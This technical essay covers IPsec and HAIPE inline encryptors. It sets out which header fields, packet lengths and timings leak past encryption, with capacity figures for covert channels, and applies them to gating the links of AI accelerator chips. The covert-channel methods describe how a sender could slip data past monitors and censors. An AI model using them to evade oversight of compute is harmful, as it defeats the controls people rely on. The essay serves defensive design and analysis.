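# Plaintext bypass and traffic-analysis leakage in inline encryptors, and what would leak through gated AI accelerator links

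## What an inline encryptor hides and what it leaves visible

An inline encryptor is a device placed in a communication link that encrypts outgoing traffic and decrypts incoming traffic. The computers on either side send and receive ordinary data, and their users may never learn that the device is there. Armed forces use inline encryptors to send classified material across networks they do not control, and companies use similar equipment to connect distant offices over the public internet.

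Good encryption hides the content of a message from anyone without the key, but not the fact that a message was sent. Computers split what they send into packets, usually no longer than about 1,500 bytes, and the network beyond the encryptor needs a readable address on each packet to deliver it. Anyone who taps the wire can read that address too, and can see how long each packet is, when it passed and how many came before it. An observer can sometimes infer a good deal from this. A malicious person or program behind the encryptor can also vary the packet lengths or timings to encode a message.

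IPsec is the internet standard for encrypting packets. Kent and Seo (2005) set out its overall design in *Security Architecture for the Internet Protocol*. They note that dedicated inline devices, or "bumps in the wire", are common in military systems and are also used in some commercial ones. The US government has its own class of IPsec-based inline devices, called High Assurance Internet Protocol Encryptors (HAIPEs). Viasat's product page, *IPS-250X HAIPE Encryptor (CHVP)*, describes a small, rugged model that fits three to a rack shelf and is certified by the National Security Agency for traffic up to Secret.

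Every inline encryptor has a red side, which carries plaintext, and a black side, which carries only ciphertext and whatever plaintext fields the rules permit. *Design and Verification of Secure Systems* (Rushby, 1981) gives a still-useful sketch of an encryptor between a host computer and a network. A red component faces the host, a black component faces the network, and a cryptographic unit connects them. Alongside that unit, an unencrypted "cleartext bypass" carries the header information that the two components must exchange. Rushby's security requirement is that the host's data must never reach the network in the clear.

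### Link encryptors and network encryptors

How much an encryptor can hide depends mostly on what is at the other end of its black-side cable. A link encryptor's cable leads to a matching encryptor. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) defines link encryption as encrypting data separately on each link of a route, so that one device encrypts the data when they leave a relay and another decrypts them when they reach the next. Because no machine between those two devices has to read anything, a link encryptor can encrypt the whole bit stream, including headers, and send encrypted filler when no data are waiting. An eavesdropper on the cable then sees the same continuous stream of random-looking bits whether the link is busy or idle.

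Link encryption leaves traffic briefly in plaintext at each relay, where whoever runs the relay can read it. A route over six cables, for example, needs six pairs of link encryptors and exposes the traffic at five relays. That may be tolerable on a private line between guarded buildings, but it defeats the purpose of encryption across the public internet, where the relays belong to strangers.

A network encryptor keeps traffic encrypted all the way from one site to the other, and only the two devices at the ends hold the key. It has to leave a readable outer header on every packet so that the routers in between can forward it. It also normally sends a packet only when a computer on the red side has sent one, so an observer on the black side can tell when the red side is silent. Network encryptors can send a steady stream as link encryptors do, which is a form of traffic-flow security, but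 Kent (2005), in *IP Encapsulating Security Payload (ESP)*, thought this was unlikely to be practical in many settings.

### One packet from red side to red side

For example, two offices might each have a red network behind a network encryptor, with the internet between them. A computer with the address 10.1.0.5 in the first office sends 1,000 bytes of data to 10.2.0.9 in the second. The packet also carries a 20-byte IP header, which holds the addresses, and a 20-byte header for TCP, the protocol that keeps track of the connection. An eavesdropper on the first office's red network can read all 1,040 bytes.

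The encryptor compares the arriving packet's headers with a list of policies. Under Kent and Seo's rules, each policy requires the device to encrypt the packet, let it cross unprotected, or discard it. The device also discards any packet that matches no policy. If a packet needs encryption, the policy leads to a security association, a one-way arrangement with the far encryptor about keys and algorithms.

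The encryptor then wraps the packet in IPsec's Encapsulating Security Payload (ESP) format. In *tunnel mode*, the entire original packet, including its header, becomes the payload. The device adds padding and a two-byte trailer, encrypts the result, and computes an integrity check value, a keyed checksum that lets the far end detect tampering. It puts a new IP header in front with the addresses of the two encryptors, while the addresses of the two computers are inside the ciphertext. IPsec also has a transport mode, which leaves the original IP header readable. Kent and Seo require tunnel mode, with narrow exceptions, whenever an encryptor handles traffic on behalf of other machines.

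If the packet uses IPv4 and an algorithm with an 8-byte starting value and a 16-byte check value, the packet that leaves on the black side is 1,096 bytes long, made up as follows.

| Part of the packet | Size | Readable on the black side? | What an eavesdropper gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer source and destination addresses | 4 bytes each | Yes | Which two encryptors, and so which two sites, are in contact |
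| Priority and congestion marks | 1 byte | Yes | The class of traffic, if the device copies the marks from the inner header |
| Total length | 2 bytes | Yes | The size of the original packet, nearly exactly |
| Protocol number | 1 byte | Yes | The value 50, which marks the packet as ESP |
| Rest of the outer IP header | 8 bytes | Yes | Little of interest |
| Security parameter index | 4 bytes | Yes | Which security association the packet belongs to |
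| Sequence number | 4 bytes | Yes | A running count of packets in that association |
| Starting value for the cipher | 8 bytes | Yes | Nothing, if the device generates it properly |
| Original packet, padding and trailer | 1,044 bytes | No | Nothing beyond the length |
| Integrity check value | 16 bytes | Yes | Nothing without the key |

An observer who knows the algorithm can use the encrypted packet's length to work out the original packet's length to within three bytes. The observer subtracts 52 bytes for the readable parts and two for the trailer, then allows for up to three bytes of alignment padding, which leaves an original packet of between 1,039 and 1,042 bytes. ESP has an optional padding field for hiding the true length, but the operator has to turn it on.

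The sequence number starts at 1 and rises by one with each packet. An eavesdropper who catches number 5,000 at noon and number 905,000 an hour later knows that the encryptor sent 900,000 packets in between, even without recording them. The security parameter index is an arbitrary label that the receiving encryptor picks, but an eavesdropper can use it to sort packets into groups. Kent and Seo allow an administrator to run a single tunnel for all traffic between two sites or a separate one for every TCP connection, and they recommend separate associations for traffic of different priority. The more finely the administrator divides the traffic, the more easily an eavesdropper can use the index to tell one activity from another.

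An eavesdropper further into the black network sees much the same fields, with a lower hop count in the outer header. The timing is less exact there because each router may briefly queue a packet, so the best place for a tap is directly outside the encryptor.

At the second office, the receiving encryptor uses the index to find the right keys, checks that the sequence number is not a repeat, verifies the check value and decrypts the packet. It removes the padding and the outer header and sends the original packet to 10.2.0.9, on a red network where an eavesdropper can again read everything. The packet is almost as the first computer sent it, but its hop count is lower and it may carry a congestion mark from a router on the way, which IPsec deliberately passes from the black side to the red.

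### Side channels, covert channels and capacity

A *side channel* is information that an observer infers from how a system behaves, without any help from the sender. The glossary entry from NIST, the US standards institute, gives the examples of an attacker who times a program or measures its power consumption to infer a secret such as a cryptographic key. With an encryptor, the observer watches the traffic. For example, a clinic might send test results through an encryptor, using a single short page for a negative result and adding a long leaflet on treatment for a positive one. An eavesdropper could tell the results apart by counting packets, even if the encryption were flawless.

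Unlike the clinic's accidental leak, a *covert channel* is deliberate: someone uses a path not meant for communication to pass information against the rules. Shirey's definition requires two cooperating parties, who may be two insiders or an insider and an outsider. The priority mark in the outer header is one example. It has six bits, and in tunnel mode the encryptor ordinarily copies it from the inner header so that routers can give urgent packets precedence. A program on the red side can set those bits to any of 64 values, and a partner with a tap on the black side can read them, so each packet can carry up to six bits of a message. Kent and Seo recognise this as a covert channel and specify a setting that writes a fixed value into the outer header instead, but the setting is optional, so a device can conform to the standard without it.

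Shirey calls this sort of channel, in which the sender writes a value somewhere and the partner reads it later, a storage channel. In a timing channel, the sender varies when things happen, for instance by delaying some packets by a few milliseconds. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for recording the traffic of AI data centres, counts deliberate timing signals as side-channels, but by Shirey's definition they are covert channels because somebody is sending them.

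*Channel capacity* is the highest rate, in bits per second, at which information can pass reliably through a channel. Where a sender can give each packet one of *N* distinguishable values, sends *r* packets a second, and every value arrives intact, the capacity is

*C* = *r* × log₂ *N*.

At 100 packets a second, the priority mark can carry 100 × log₂ 64, or 600 bits per second. If the encryptor writes a fixed value, *N* falls to 1 and the capacity falls to zero.

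Noise lowers the figure. Say that the sender uses timing instead, with an early packet for 0 and a late one for 1, and that random delays in the network cause the partner to misread a fraction *p* of the packets. If the errors are independent of one another, the capacity becomes

*C* = *r* × (1 − *H*(*p*)), where *H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

With 11% of the packets misread, *H* is about one half, so 100 packets a second carry about 50 bits per second. The noise halves the channel's capacity, but the sender can still get the message through by repeating and cross-checking it. At 50 bits per second, a 256-bit encryption key would leak in about five seconds, but a 100-gigabyte file would take about 500 years.

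### The outsider and the untrusted sender

These definitions correspond to two different adversaries. The first is an outsider who taps the black side without a key or an accomplice on the red side, and can only observe the patterns that the red side's work happens to produce. The second is an untrusted sender on the red side trying to send information out, such as a malicious program, a disloyal employee or the organisation that runs the computers. The sender already has the secret and needs only a feature of the traffic that the encryptor leaves unchanged and a partner who knows which feature to watch.

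IPsec has measures against both adversaries. Extra padding and dummy packets make the outsider's inferences harder, and the fixed priority value removes one way for the sender to signal. But a measure that stops one adversary may do nothing about the other. For example, fixing the priority value leaves packet lengths as informative to the outsider as before.

A field that reveals nothing in normal use can still carry a message from an untrusted sender. Cankaya and colleagues discuss one example, the 32-bit initial sequence number that TCP uses to begin each connection. This number should be unpredictable, because an attacker who can guess it may be able to hijack the connection. A properly random number reveals nothing to an outsider, but a sender who chooses the number can replace it with 32 bits of an encrypted message, which looks just as random. Tunnel mode encrypts this number, but it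 is exposed on a link where TCP headers stay readable. Judging whether an untrusted sender could use a visible field therefore depends on who sets the field and how many values it could take, not only on what it reveals in normal use.

In an ordinary military network, the owner of the encryptor and the owner of the secrets are on the same side, and the untrusted sender is an intruder. With AI chips, the owner may be the party that a gate, a device that monitors or limits what passes over the chip's links, has to constrain. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose a processor between the chip and the rest of the world, whose rules could be set by anyone from the owner to a quorum of states. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) plan for adversaries who try to get round such rules,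 whether secretly or openly. Outsiders are still a threat too, so Cankaya and colleagues require both that a data centre's operator be unable to hide significant amounts of information in the monitored traffic and that the inspector be unable to extract the operator's secrets from the monitoring device.

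## The cleartext bypass and the checks placed on it

Every network encryptor has to let some fields through in the clear, so its designers must decide which fields those are and what will check them. Rushby's 1981 sketch of an encryptor sorts the device's parts by how much trust each requires. The black component cannot read the ciphertext it sends, so it relies on the red component to supply each packet's header over the cleartext bypass.

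The red component holds all the host's data in plaintext, and the bypass gives it a wire around the encryption. A programming error or planted malicious code could send user data down that wire. Rushby thought the red software would be too large and complex to verify, so he proposed putting a small component called a censor in the bypass. The censor passes only traffic that looks like a legitimate exchange of protocol information.

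### Trusting only the censor

In this design each component has its own box, and the wires just described are the only connections between the boxes. Everything the red software sends out must either be encrypted by the cryptographic unit or get past the censor on the bypass. The black software receives only ciphertext and what the censor lets through, so it has none of the user's plaintext to leak. The cryptographic unit must work correctly, but Rushby treated it as a trusted physical device. The censor is therefore the only software whose failure could put the host's data on the network, and it may be small enough to verify completely.

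Rushby contrasted this with the ACCAT Guard, a system that passed messages between a highly classified computer and a less classified one. A human "Security Watch Officer" had to approve each message going down to the less classified computer. The Guard's builders started from an operating system kernel that forbade all downward flow, so they needed trusted programs to get around that rule, and verifying those programs took far more effort than they had planned. Rushby proposed accepting from the start that red and black must communicate, and specifying exactly which channels they may use.

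The argument weakens a little in practice. Rushby expected that many builders would save money by running all the components on one processor, with a small "separation kernel" to keep them apart. Someone would then have to verify the kernel as well as the censor. The argument also wrongly assumes that encryption removes everything useful from the packets that go through the cryptographic unit. The length and timing of each packet survive encryption, and malicious red software can vary both, so even a perfect censor leaves that route open. Padlipsky, Snow and Karger had similarly argued in a 1978 MITRE Corporation report, *Limitations of End-to-End Encryption in Secure Computer Networks*, that a malicious program on a host could signal to an accomplice in the network through readable headers and the lengths and timing of messages, however strong the encryption.

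### How much leakage is acceptable

Rushby claimed that a fairly simple censor could reduce illicit communication over the bypass to an acceptable level, but gave no figure for that level or for what a censor would achieve. As a rough test, suppose a censor checks only the format of each header: the addresses exist, the numbers are in range and nothing is too long. This stops the red component from sending a document openly through the bypass. But the censor cannot tell whether a priority mark of 17 describes the packet or is the next six bits of a stolen file. On a line that carries 50 packets a second, a six-bit field that the sender can set freely would still leak 300 bits per second.

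The US Department of Defense's criteria for evaluating secure computers, first published in 1983, included figures for acceptable covert channel speeds. *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (Gligor, 1993) explained how to apply them. Designers should eliminate covert channels faster than 0.1 bits per second where possible, and limit any they cannot eliminate to 1 bit per second or less. The system should be able to record the use of channels faster than 0.1 bits per second, and designers can ignore slower ones. A channel faster than 100 bits per second seemed out of place in a secure system, because that was about the speed of an old computer terminal or of a person typing.

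The format-checking censor fails that standard by a wide margin. A censor that also limits which values a field may take, or how often they may change, could meet it. Such a censor would need little more than a short list and a timer, so Rushby was probably right that a censor can be simple. But these limits interfere with the field's intended use.

Gligor was not satisfied with the thresholds either, and noted that no specific policy justified them. They rested mainly on a judgement that closing channels slows computers down and that 1 bit per second is tolerable in most settings. Two of the guide's examples show how much the tolerable rate depends on the secret. In one, a system holds up to 10,000 satellite images of crops, each about two million bits. A covert channel of 10,000 bits per second leaks one image in about 200 seconds, or 18 in an hour, less than 0.2% of the collection. Gligor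 considered that threat negligible. In the other, a system produces 64-bit encryption keys that stay in use for eight hours. A channel of 0.1 bits per second leaks a key in under 11 minutes, so Gligor suggested a limit of 0.002 bits per second, at which the key would expire before all of it leaked.

The guide also lists auditing as a deterrent for channels that designers cannot close. With encryptors too, auditing is limited because a sender can encrypt the message before leaking it. An auditor who notices odd priority marks may never learn what they carried, or whether they carried anything.

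Gligor's guide covers operating systems and does not deal explicitly with networks, though it describes the issues as similar. One important difference is that a channel in a packet header gets faster whenever the packet rate increases, whereas programs in the guide's worked examples signal by filling a table or creating directories, at about 47 and 0.6 bits per second respectively.

### Priority marks

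In an IPsec device, the bypass is mostly a set of rules for building the outer header. (IPsec also uses the word "bypass" for something different, a policy that lets whole packets cross unencrypted.) The priority mark, formally the differentiated services code point (DSCP), is the field that most obviously has to cross, because without it the routers on the black side cannot put a telephone call ahead of a file transfer. Anyone watching can use the mark to pick out the calls, even if no insider is using it to signal.

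The mark can also travel inwards. Routers may change it along the way, as the IETF's *Differentiated Services and Tunnels* discusses, and the receiving encryptor could pass the changed value to the red side. Someone on the black side could then use the mark to send instructions to a malicious program on the red side.

In *The Silence of the LANs*, Schulz, Sadeghi and Varadharajan searched the IPsec standard and the code of Linux and OpenBSD for channels of this sort. They found reasonable protection on the inward side. Under the standard, the receiving device discards the outer mark unless an administrator has chosen otherwise. Linux followed this rule, and OpenBSD discarded the mark in every case. On the outward side, both systems gave an insider the full six bits per packet. Schulz and colleagues wrote that the standard describes no countermeasure in that direction, overlooking its optional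 setting for a fixed outer value. However, that setting offers little protection because these two widely used systems did not apply it by default.

### Congestion marks

Next to the priority mark are two bits for explicit congestion notification (ECN), which lets a router signal congestion by marking a packet instead of discarding it. The receiving computer reports the mark to the sender, which then slows down. Without ECN, a router with a full queue discards packets, and the sender slows down when it detects the losses. The two bits have four values: one for traffic that does not support ECN, two for traffic that does, and one that means "congestion experienced".

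A router in the black network can mark only the outer header, which the receiving encryptor removes. Unless that encryptor copies the mark to the inner header, the computers on the red side get no notice of the congestion. *Tunnelling of Explicit Congestion Notification* (Briscoe, 2010) sets the rules for this copying. The sending encryptor copies the two bits used for explicit congestion notification (ECN) from the inner header to the outer one. If the outer header arrives with a congestion mark and the inner packet supports ECN, the receiving encryptor puts the mark on the packet it delivers to the red side.

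In an appendix, Briscoe called the goals of IPsec and ECN "mutually incompatible". IPsec is meant to stop information from passing between the red side and strangers on the black side, while ECN carries information from routers on the black side to computers on the red side. IPsec's integrity check also cannot protect the two ECN bits, because routers must be able to change them.

Earlier standards gave more weight to secrecy. They had an optional mode in which the encryptor cleared the outer bits. This closed the channel completely, but routers went back to discarding packets. In 2005 Kent and Seo dropped that mode from IPsec because they considered a channel of two bits per packet a manageable risk. The rules for unencrypted tunnels did not change at the same time, so, as Briscoe pointed out, those tunnels perversely blocked the channel while IPsec tunnels did not. Briscoe's solution was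 to make every tunnel copy the bits. A mode that clears them still exists, but it is meant for compatibility with old equipment that does not understand congestion marks.

The case for copying the bits outwards is weaker than the case for letting congestion marks in. If a packet has already been marked for congestion on the red side, its inner header carries the mark to the far end anyway. Briscoe acknowledged that existing congestion control works whether or not the sending encryptor copies the mark. The more specialised reasons for copying it were that a newer scheme, pre-congestion notification, cuts off too much traffic if encryptors reset the marks, and that network operators like to measure how much congestion packets have met so far. An encryptor could instead write the same "supports ECN" value on every outgoing packet, which would close the outward channel and still let congestion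 marks in. However, this would depart from the standard, and the far encryptor would have to discard any marked packet whose sender did not support ECN.

Under Kent and Seo's rules, an attacker on the black side can send one bit per packet inwards by adding or withholding congestion marks. Briscoe's rules raise this to about 1.6 bits (log₂ 3) for some packets, because they let routers signal two levels of congestion, so those packets can arrive in any of three states.

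Briscoe warned that an administrator who allows both kinds of mark through should add their bits together, which makes eight bits per packet outwards. Briscoe also said that the priority mark is not copied by default, but given what Schulz and colleagues found, that seems to be true only in the inward direction.

Measuring the risk in bits per packet seems to be a mistake, because the leakage rate also depends on how many packets are sent. Two bits per packet is small on a slow line, but at 100,000 packets a second it comes to 200,000 bits per second, or 2,000 times the rate that already seemed too high for the Defense Department's secure computers. The standards don't limit the packet rate, so a channel that was manageable when they were written can become serious when the operator buys a faster line.

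### Flow labels

IPv6, the newer version of the internet protocol, has a 20-bit flow label in its header. A computer puts the same label on all the packets of one conversation so routers can keep them on one path without looking deeper into each packet. The label's value is arbitrary, so an untrusted sender can hide a message in it as easily as in TCP's initial sequence number.

IPsec's rules allow a computer that encrypts its own traffic to copy the flow label into the outer header, but they do not allow a gateway to do so. Two computers behind a gateway might choose the same label, and routers would then treat their traffic as a single flow. An inline encryptor that follows the standard should therefore write its own label. However, *Method for network communication past encryption devices* (Charan, Bouvin and colleagues, 2015), a patent that came out of work for the US Department of Defense,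 lists the flow label among the fields that may cross an encryptor unchanged, so some military devices may copy it.

If a device passed the flow label as well as the priority and congestion marks, an insider could send 28 bits in each packet. At 100,000 packets a second, that is 2.8 million bits per second, enough to send a 100-gigabyte file in a little over three days.

### Fragmentation and path size

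An IPv4 router can split a packet that is too long for the next link, unless the sender has set a one-bit "don't fragment" flag. Kent and Seo require every IPsec device to let the administrator choose, for each security association, whether to set this flag in the outer header, clear it, or copy it from the inner header. If the device copies it, an insider can leak one bit per packet through the unencrypted outer header.

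When Schulz and colleagues examined the code, Linux copied the flag by default. OpenBSD handled the flag properly but accidentally copied the adjacent bit, which has no function. This leak was just as large and perhaps harder to find, since few administrators would think to look for a setting that controls an unused bit.

When the flag is set, a router that receives a packet too long to forward discards it and sends back an error message stating the largest size it can handle. Computers use these messages to find the longest packet a route can carry. Here the router sends the message to the encryptor, whose address is in the outer header, so the information still has to travel inwards to the computers behind it. The message carries no proof of who sent it.

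Kent and Seo require the device to let an administrator accept or reject such messages by type. If the device rejects them, red-side computers may keep sending packets that are too long, with no indication of why they disappear. If it accepts one, it records the new limit. When a red-side computer next sends a packet that exceeds the limit and forbids fragmentation, the device discards the packet and sends back its own error message giving the permitted size. Kent and Seo suggest that the device ignore reported limits below a minimum size, so that an attacker cannot cripple a connection with a very small one.

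An attacker on the black side can also send a message by choosing which size to report. Schulz and colleagues counted 169 sizes that might reach the red side. The channel is slow because computers accept a smaller limit at once but typically wait two minutes before trying a larger one. The researchers estimated that an attacker could send at most 84 one-bit signals in each two-minute period, which is 0.7 bits per second, although they printed 5.18. They proposed passing on only the ten most common sizes, with a change every two minutes on average. That reduces the channel to log₂ 10 ÷ 120, or about 0.03 bits per second. In the meantime, the encryptor can keep connections working by splitting and reassembling long packets itself, which takes extra processing.

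Fragments also complicate the policy that lets whole packets cross unencrypted. An administrator might require encryption for remote logins between two computers but let their news traffic pass in the clear. The device tells the two apart by port number, which normally appears only in a packet's first fragment. Kent and Seo describe how an attacker could forge a later fragment that crosses as news and then overlaps part of a protected login packet when the receiving computer reassembles it. They therefore require the device to keep track of related fragments whenever it lets traffic through based on port numbers, so a censor for this kind of bypass cannot check each packet in isolation.

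### What is public about HAIPE

All these rules come from open standards and code. Much less is public about HAIPE devices, though they are based on IPsec. Charan and colleagues list the priority mark, the congestion mark, the IPv6 traffic class (which contains both marks) and the flow label as fields that may pass. A follow-up application from 2016, also titled *Method for Network Communication Past Encryption Devices*, states that a HAIPE device "in bypass mode" leaves some header bits unchanged. This is good evidence that some HAIPE devices have a configurable bypass and that its users know which fields cross it.

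These patents are not specifications, however, and they do not establish which fields a HAIPE device passes by default or whether an administrator can switch each one on or off separately. They also do not establish whether the device can restrict a field to a few values, limit how often it changes, or record unusual patterns. Something in the device must do the censor's job, but what it checks is not public.

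Isode's *Using IP Crypto over HF*, a software company's paper on long-range military radio, recommends using the priority mark to tell the black side how urgent a message is. For encryptors that do not pass the mark, it suggests using 32 network addresses, one for each combination of priority and delivery method. The choice of address carries log₂ 32 = 5 bits per packet. Blocking the six-bit priority field therefore reduces the capacity by only one bit per packet, because operators still need the information on the black side and send it through the address instead.

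Destination addresses are hard to censor because the encryptor cannot replace them with a fixed value and still have packets reach the right site. Schulz and colleagues point out that an insider in a network with several sites can signal by choosing which site to address. With 16 possible destinations, each packet can carry four bits.

### Why operators want the bypass

An encryptor that passed only addresses in cleartext would be easier to defend, but it would split the network into parts that cannot coordinate. The entire black network appears to a computer on the red side as a single hop to the other site, so the computer cannot detect whether a link is congested, has failed or has slowed. Equipment on the black side can detect queues and failures, but not which packets belong to the same call or file.

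Sherwood Droz's master's thesis at Worcester Polytechnic Institute, *An IPsec Compatible Implementation of DBRA and IP-ABR* (2005), dealt with a case of this on satellite links. A satellite's capacity can fall suddenly in bad weather, and computers may take a second or more to detect the change. Earlier work had produced a proxy, a program that adjusts traffic passing through it. In TCP, the receiving computer regularly reports how much data it can accept, and the proxy rewrote that number to hold each connection to a fair share. When the capacity of a test link fell from 1.5 million to 750,000 bits per second, the connections slowed down smoothly and lost no data.

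Encryption separated the proxy from the controller that gave it instructions. The proxy must be on the red side because it reads and changes TCP headers, while the controller must be on the black side to watch the satellite channel. Sherwood Droz considered giving the controller the keys, but the satellite would then have held the keys of every organisation that used it, so one break-in would have exposed them all. Ordinary control messages might have crossed the encryptor, but a careful administrator would block them.

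In one solution that Sherwood Droz built, the controller wrote its instructions into the congestion bits (the ECN fields) of encrypted packets already passing through the satellite. The receiving encryptor carried the marks across to the red side as usual, and the proxy read them there. This used no extra satellite capacity. In tests with five PCs and a simulated satellite link, the controller set the bandwidth of connections on the far side of the encryptor. The network lost the ordinary use of ECN, but Sherwood Droz thought this unimportant when the proxy was already preventing congestion.

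Sherwood Droz warned in the thesis that anyone on the black side could read or forge the instructions, because they travelled unencrypted. A forger could jam an important link by promising bandwidth that did not exist. Worse, others could use the same method to move data into and out of the red networks, which Droz called an unacceptable breach of security. One proposed remedy was to add a second layer of encryption over the whole stream, including the instructions, between the satellite and each site.

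Charan and colleagues extended the idea by placing an adapter on each side of each encryptor. The adapters exchange messages by writing to the pass-through fields, and special packets mark the start and end of each message. One use is to detect a flood of fake traffic. The encryptor discards the fake packets because they fail its integrity check, so they never reach the red side, and on the black side they can't be distinguished from real ones. The red-side adapter therefore sends the black-side adapter a running count of the data it has received. If the black-side adapter has counted far more, an attack is probably under way.

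The 2016 application describes a way to measure bandwidth. The red-side adapter sends ten packets addressed to the far site, one for each possible answer from 1 to 10 megabits per second. The black-side adapter measures the available bandwidth, forwards only the packet that stands for the right answer and drops the other nine. An adapter at the far site then reports back which packet arrived. This moves about 3.3 bits from the black side to the red side without anyone writing to a header field on the way in, so clearing the fields on arrival would not have stopped it.

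These all work like covert channels, except that they are permitted. Engineers got them to work, which suggests that a malicious program could use the same fields in the same way. A censor strict enough to stop that program would probably stop the adapters too, unless it could recognise their messages, and that would require a much more complicated censor than the one Rushby had in mind.

Isode proposed separating the two directions. Red-to-black information is limited to a priority and a delivery method for each packet. All the information the red side needs about the black side, including when to slow down and which packets got through, comes in through a data diode, a device that physically or logically lets data flow only one way. The diode can carry detailed reports in without giving an insider any new way to send data out. It does not stop an attacker on the black side from sending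 instructions in, so it suits operators who worry more about leaks than about remote control.

### What each restriction would cost

Suppose that an encryptor sends 100,000 packets a second, which with full-length packets is a little over a gigabit per second, and that it copies the six-bit priority mark from the red side. An untrusted sender who controls every packet can choose among 64 values each time, and the capacity is

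100,000 × log₂ 64 = 600,000 bits per second.

If the censor permits only four values, each packet carries two bits and the capacity falls to 200,000 bits per second. Removing 60 of the 64 values cuts capacity only by two-thirds because capacity depends on the logarithm of the number of choices. Limiting how often the mark may change reduces capacity far more. If the censor keeps the four values but allows only one change a second, the sender makes one choice among four each second instead of 100,000, and the capacity falls to 2 bits per second.

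| Rule for the priority mark | Capacity | Time to leak a 256-bit key | Time to leak a 100-gigabyte file | Cost to the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of 64 values on each packet | 600 kbit/s | 0.4 milliseconds | 15 days | None |
| Any of 4 values on each packet | 200 kbit/s | 1.3 milliseconds | 46 days | Fewer classes of traffic |
| One of 4 values, chosen once a second | 2 bit/s | About 2 minutes | About 12,700 years | Calls and file transfers in the same second get the same priority |
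| One fixed value | 0 | Never | Never | No priorities at all |

Cutting the mark to four values would do little harm in many networks. Four are enough for the battlefield network described in the 2016 application, which has four queues, for voice, video, fire-control messages and images, and sends voice first. A network that makes finer distinctions, such as between a commander's calls and everyone else's, would have to drop some of them.

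The limit of one change a second is much more damaging. With many computers behind the encryptor, voice and file packets alternate thousands of times a second, and the device would have to give them all the same mark. Marking them all as voice would let file transfers fill the queue meant for calls, while marking them all as files would make calls break up whenever the network was busy. The rule might not affect sites that carry only one kind of traffic at a time, but for a mixed site it is nearly as bad as having no priorities.

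The figure of 2 bits per second also depends on how the censor applies the rule. If the mark can change only when a clock ticks, the sender can choose only one of four values at each tick. If the censor instead allows one change at any point within each second, the storage channel becomes a timing channel, because the sender can also choose which of the 100,000 packets is the first to carry the new mark. With three possible new values and the option of no change, that makes 300,001 possibilities, and the capacity rises to about 18 bits per second.

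Even 2 bits per second is above the Defense Department's limit of 1 bit per second. To reach 0.1 bits per second with four values, the censor would have to allow only one change every 20 seconds. In practice this would protect a large file, but a 256-bit key would still leak in about 43 minutes.

An administrator could keep the priorities by setting up four tunnels, one for each class of traffic and each with a fixed mark, but this would let the sender leak data again. Every ESP packet carries a readable index that shows which tunnel it belongs to. The sender can choose a tunnel for each packet by labelling it as voice, video or something else, and the observer can read that choice from the index. Each packet again carries two bits, so the capacity returns to 200,000 bits per second.

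## What packet size, timing and volume give away

Suppose an encryptor writes a fixed value into every header field that a sender could influence, and sends all traffic between two sites through a single tunnel. The bypass then carries almost nothing worth censoring, but an observer on the black side can still see the length, timing and number of the packets.

### Why strong encryption leaves length visible

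A cipher has perfect secrecy if seeing the ciphertext does not change the odds of any possible message. The textbook example is the one-time pad, which combines each message with a random key of the same length and never reuses a key. McCurley points out in *Language Modeling and Encryption on Packet Switched Networks* that the one-time pad has perfect secrecy only if all possible messages have the same length, which most theorists assume. If a general sends either "attack" or "hold", a six-letter ciphertext means "attack", no matter how good the key is.

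Padding both orders to six letters would solve the general's problem, but padding works only when messages have a maximum length. McCurley cites a proof by Chor and Kushilevitz that no cipher can have perfect secrecy over an infinite set of messages, and one by Goldreich that ciphers meeting a weaker, more practical standard must also leak something about length. An encryptor could pad every packet to the maximum packet size, but a long file would still need more packets than a short one.

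Programs also tend to split their data at meaningful points. The images on a web page usually travel in different packets from the text, and chat programs often send one line at a time. McCurley compares this to a document with every letter encrypted but the spaces left in, so that a one-letter word is probably "a" or "I". McCurley plotted the word lengths in English, French and German versions of *Anna Karenina*, and the French version clearly differed from the other two. This was only an illustration, since few systems expose word boundaries so directly, but encrypted telephone calls and chatbots come fairly close.

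### Must an efficient system leak?

McCurley doubted that any reasonable definition of secure encryption was possible on the internet, but did not claim to have proved it. Liu, Cheng and Liu (2026), in *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic*, offer a proof that leakage is unavoidable in systems that put efficiency first. Imagine a site that is doing one of two things, such as making calls or transferring files, and an observer who wants to know which. The proof has five premises:

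1. The activities differ. Before encryption, some measurable feature of the traffic, such as the number of bytes sent in ten seconds, has averages for the two activities that are at least Δ apart.
2. Distortion has a limit. Encryption and the network change the packets' lengths and timings, but the average distance between the traffic as sent and the traffic as it arrives is at most *C*.
3. The feature is stable. If two recordings of traffic are a distance *d* apart, the feature differs between them by at most *L* × *d*.
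4. The observer's equipment is good enough to preserve at least a fraction ρ of any difference in the feature.
5. The distortion is small compared with the difference between the activities: *C* < Δ/2*L*.

The proof itself is short. Distortion can move each activity's average by at most *LC*, so the averages are still at least Δ − 2*LC* apart when the traffic reaches the observer. The fifth premise guarantees that this is more than zero, and the observer preserves a fraction ρ of it. Standard inequalities then turn the gap into information. If the two activities are equally likely, the observer learns at least

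*I* ≥ (1 / (2 ln 2)) × (ρ(Δ − 2*LC*) / 2)² bits.

In an example from Liu and colleagues, ρ is 0.8, Δ is 1 and *LC* is 0.2. An observer who guesses as well as possible is then right at least 62% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. By the formula, that observer learns at least 0.04 bits.

The conclusion follows from the five premises, but efficiency supports only the second. A system with limits on bandwidth and delay can't distort its traffic without bound, so *C* must be finite, but it may be larger than Δ/2*L*. Liu and colleagues list the fifth premise as a separate condition in their theorem, but leave it out when they summarise the result as saying that an efficient system must leak whenever at least two of its applications are distinguishable.

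As a counterexample, suppose a sensor sends a 400-byte message when all is well and a 600-byte message when something is wrong, always at the same time of day. If the encryptor pads the shorter message to 600 bytes, the observer learns nothing. When the two messages are equally common, this adds 20% to the traffic, which many owners would consider efficient enough. Here Δ is 200 bytes, *L* is 1 and *C* is 200 bytes. The fifth premise allows only 100 bytes, so the theorem does not apply.

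Distortion is also a poor measure of protection. If an encryptor added exactly 500 bytes to every message, *C* would be much larger, but the lengths of the two messages would still differ by 200 bytes.

A weaker claim is probably still true of most networks. Video, telephone calls and instant messages differ so much in volume and timing that making them look alike would take a great deal of padding or delay, and a call becomes unpleasant if the delay exceeds about 150 milliseconds. How much an efficient system must leak therefore depends on how much its owner's activities differ, so there is no general answer.

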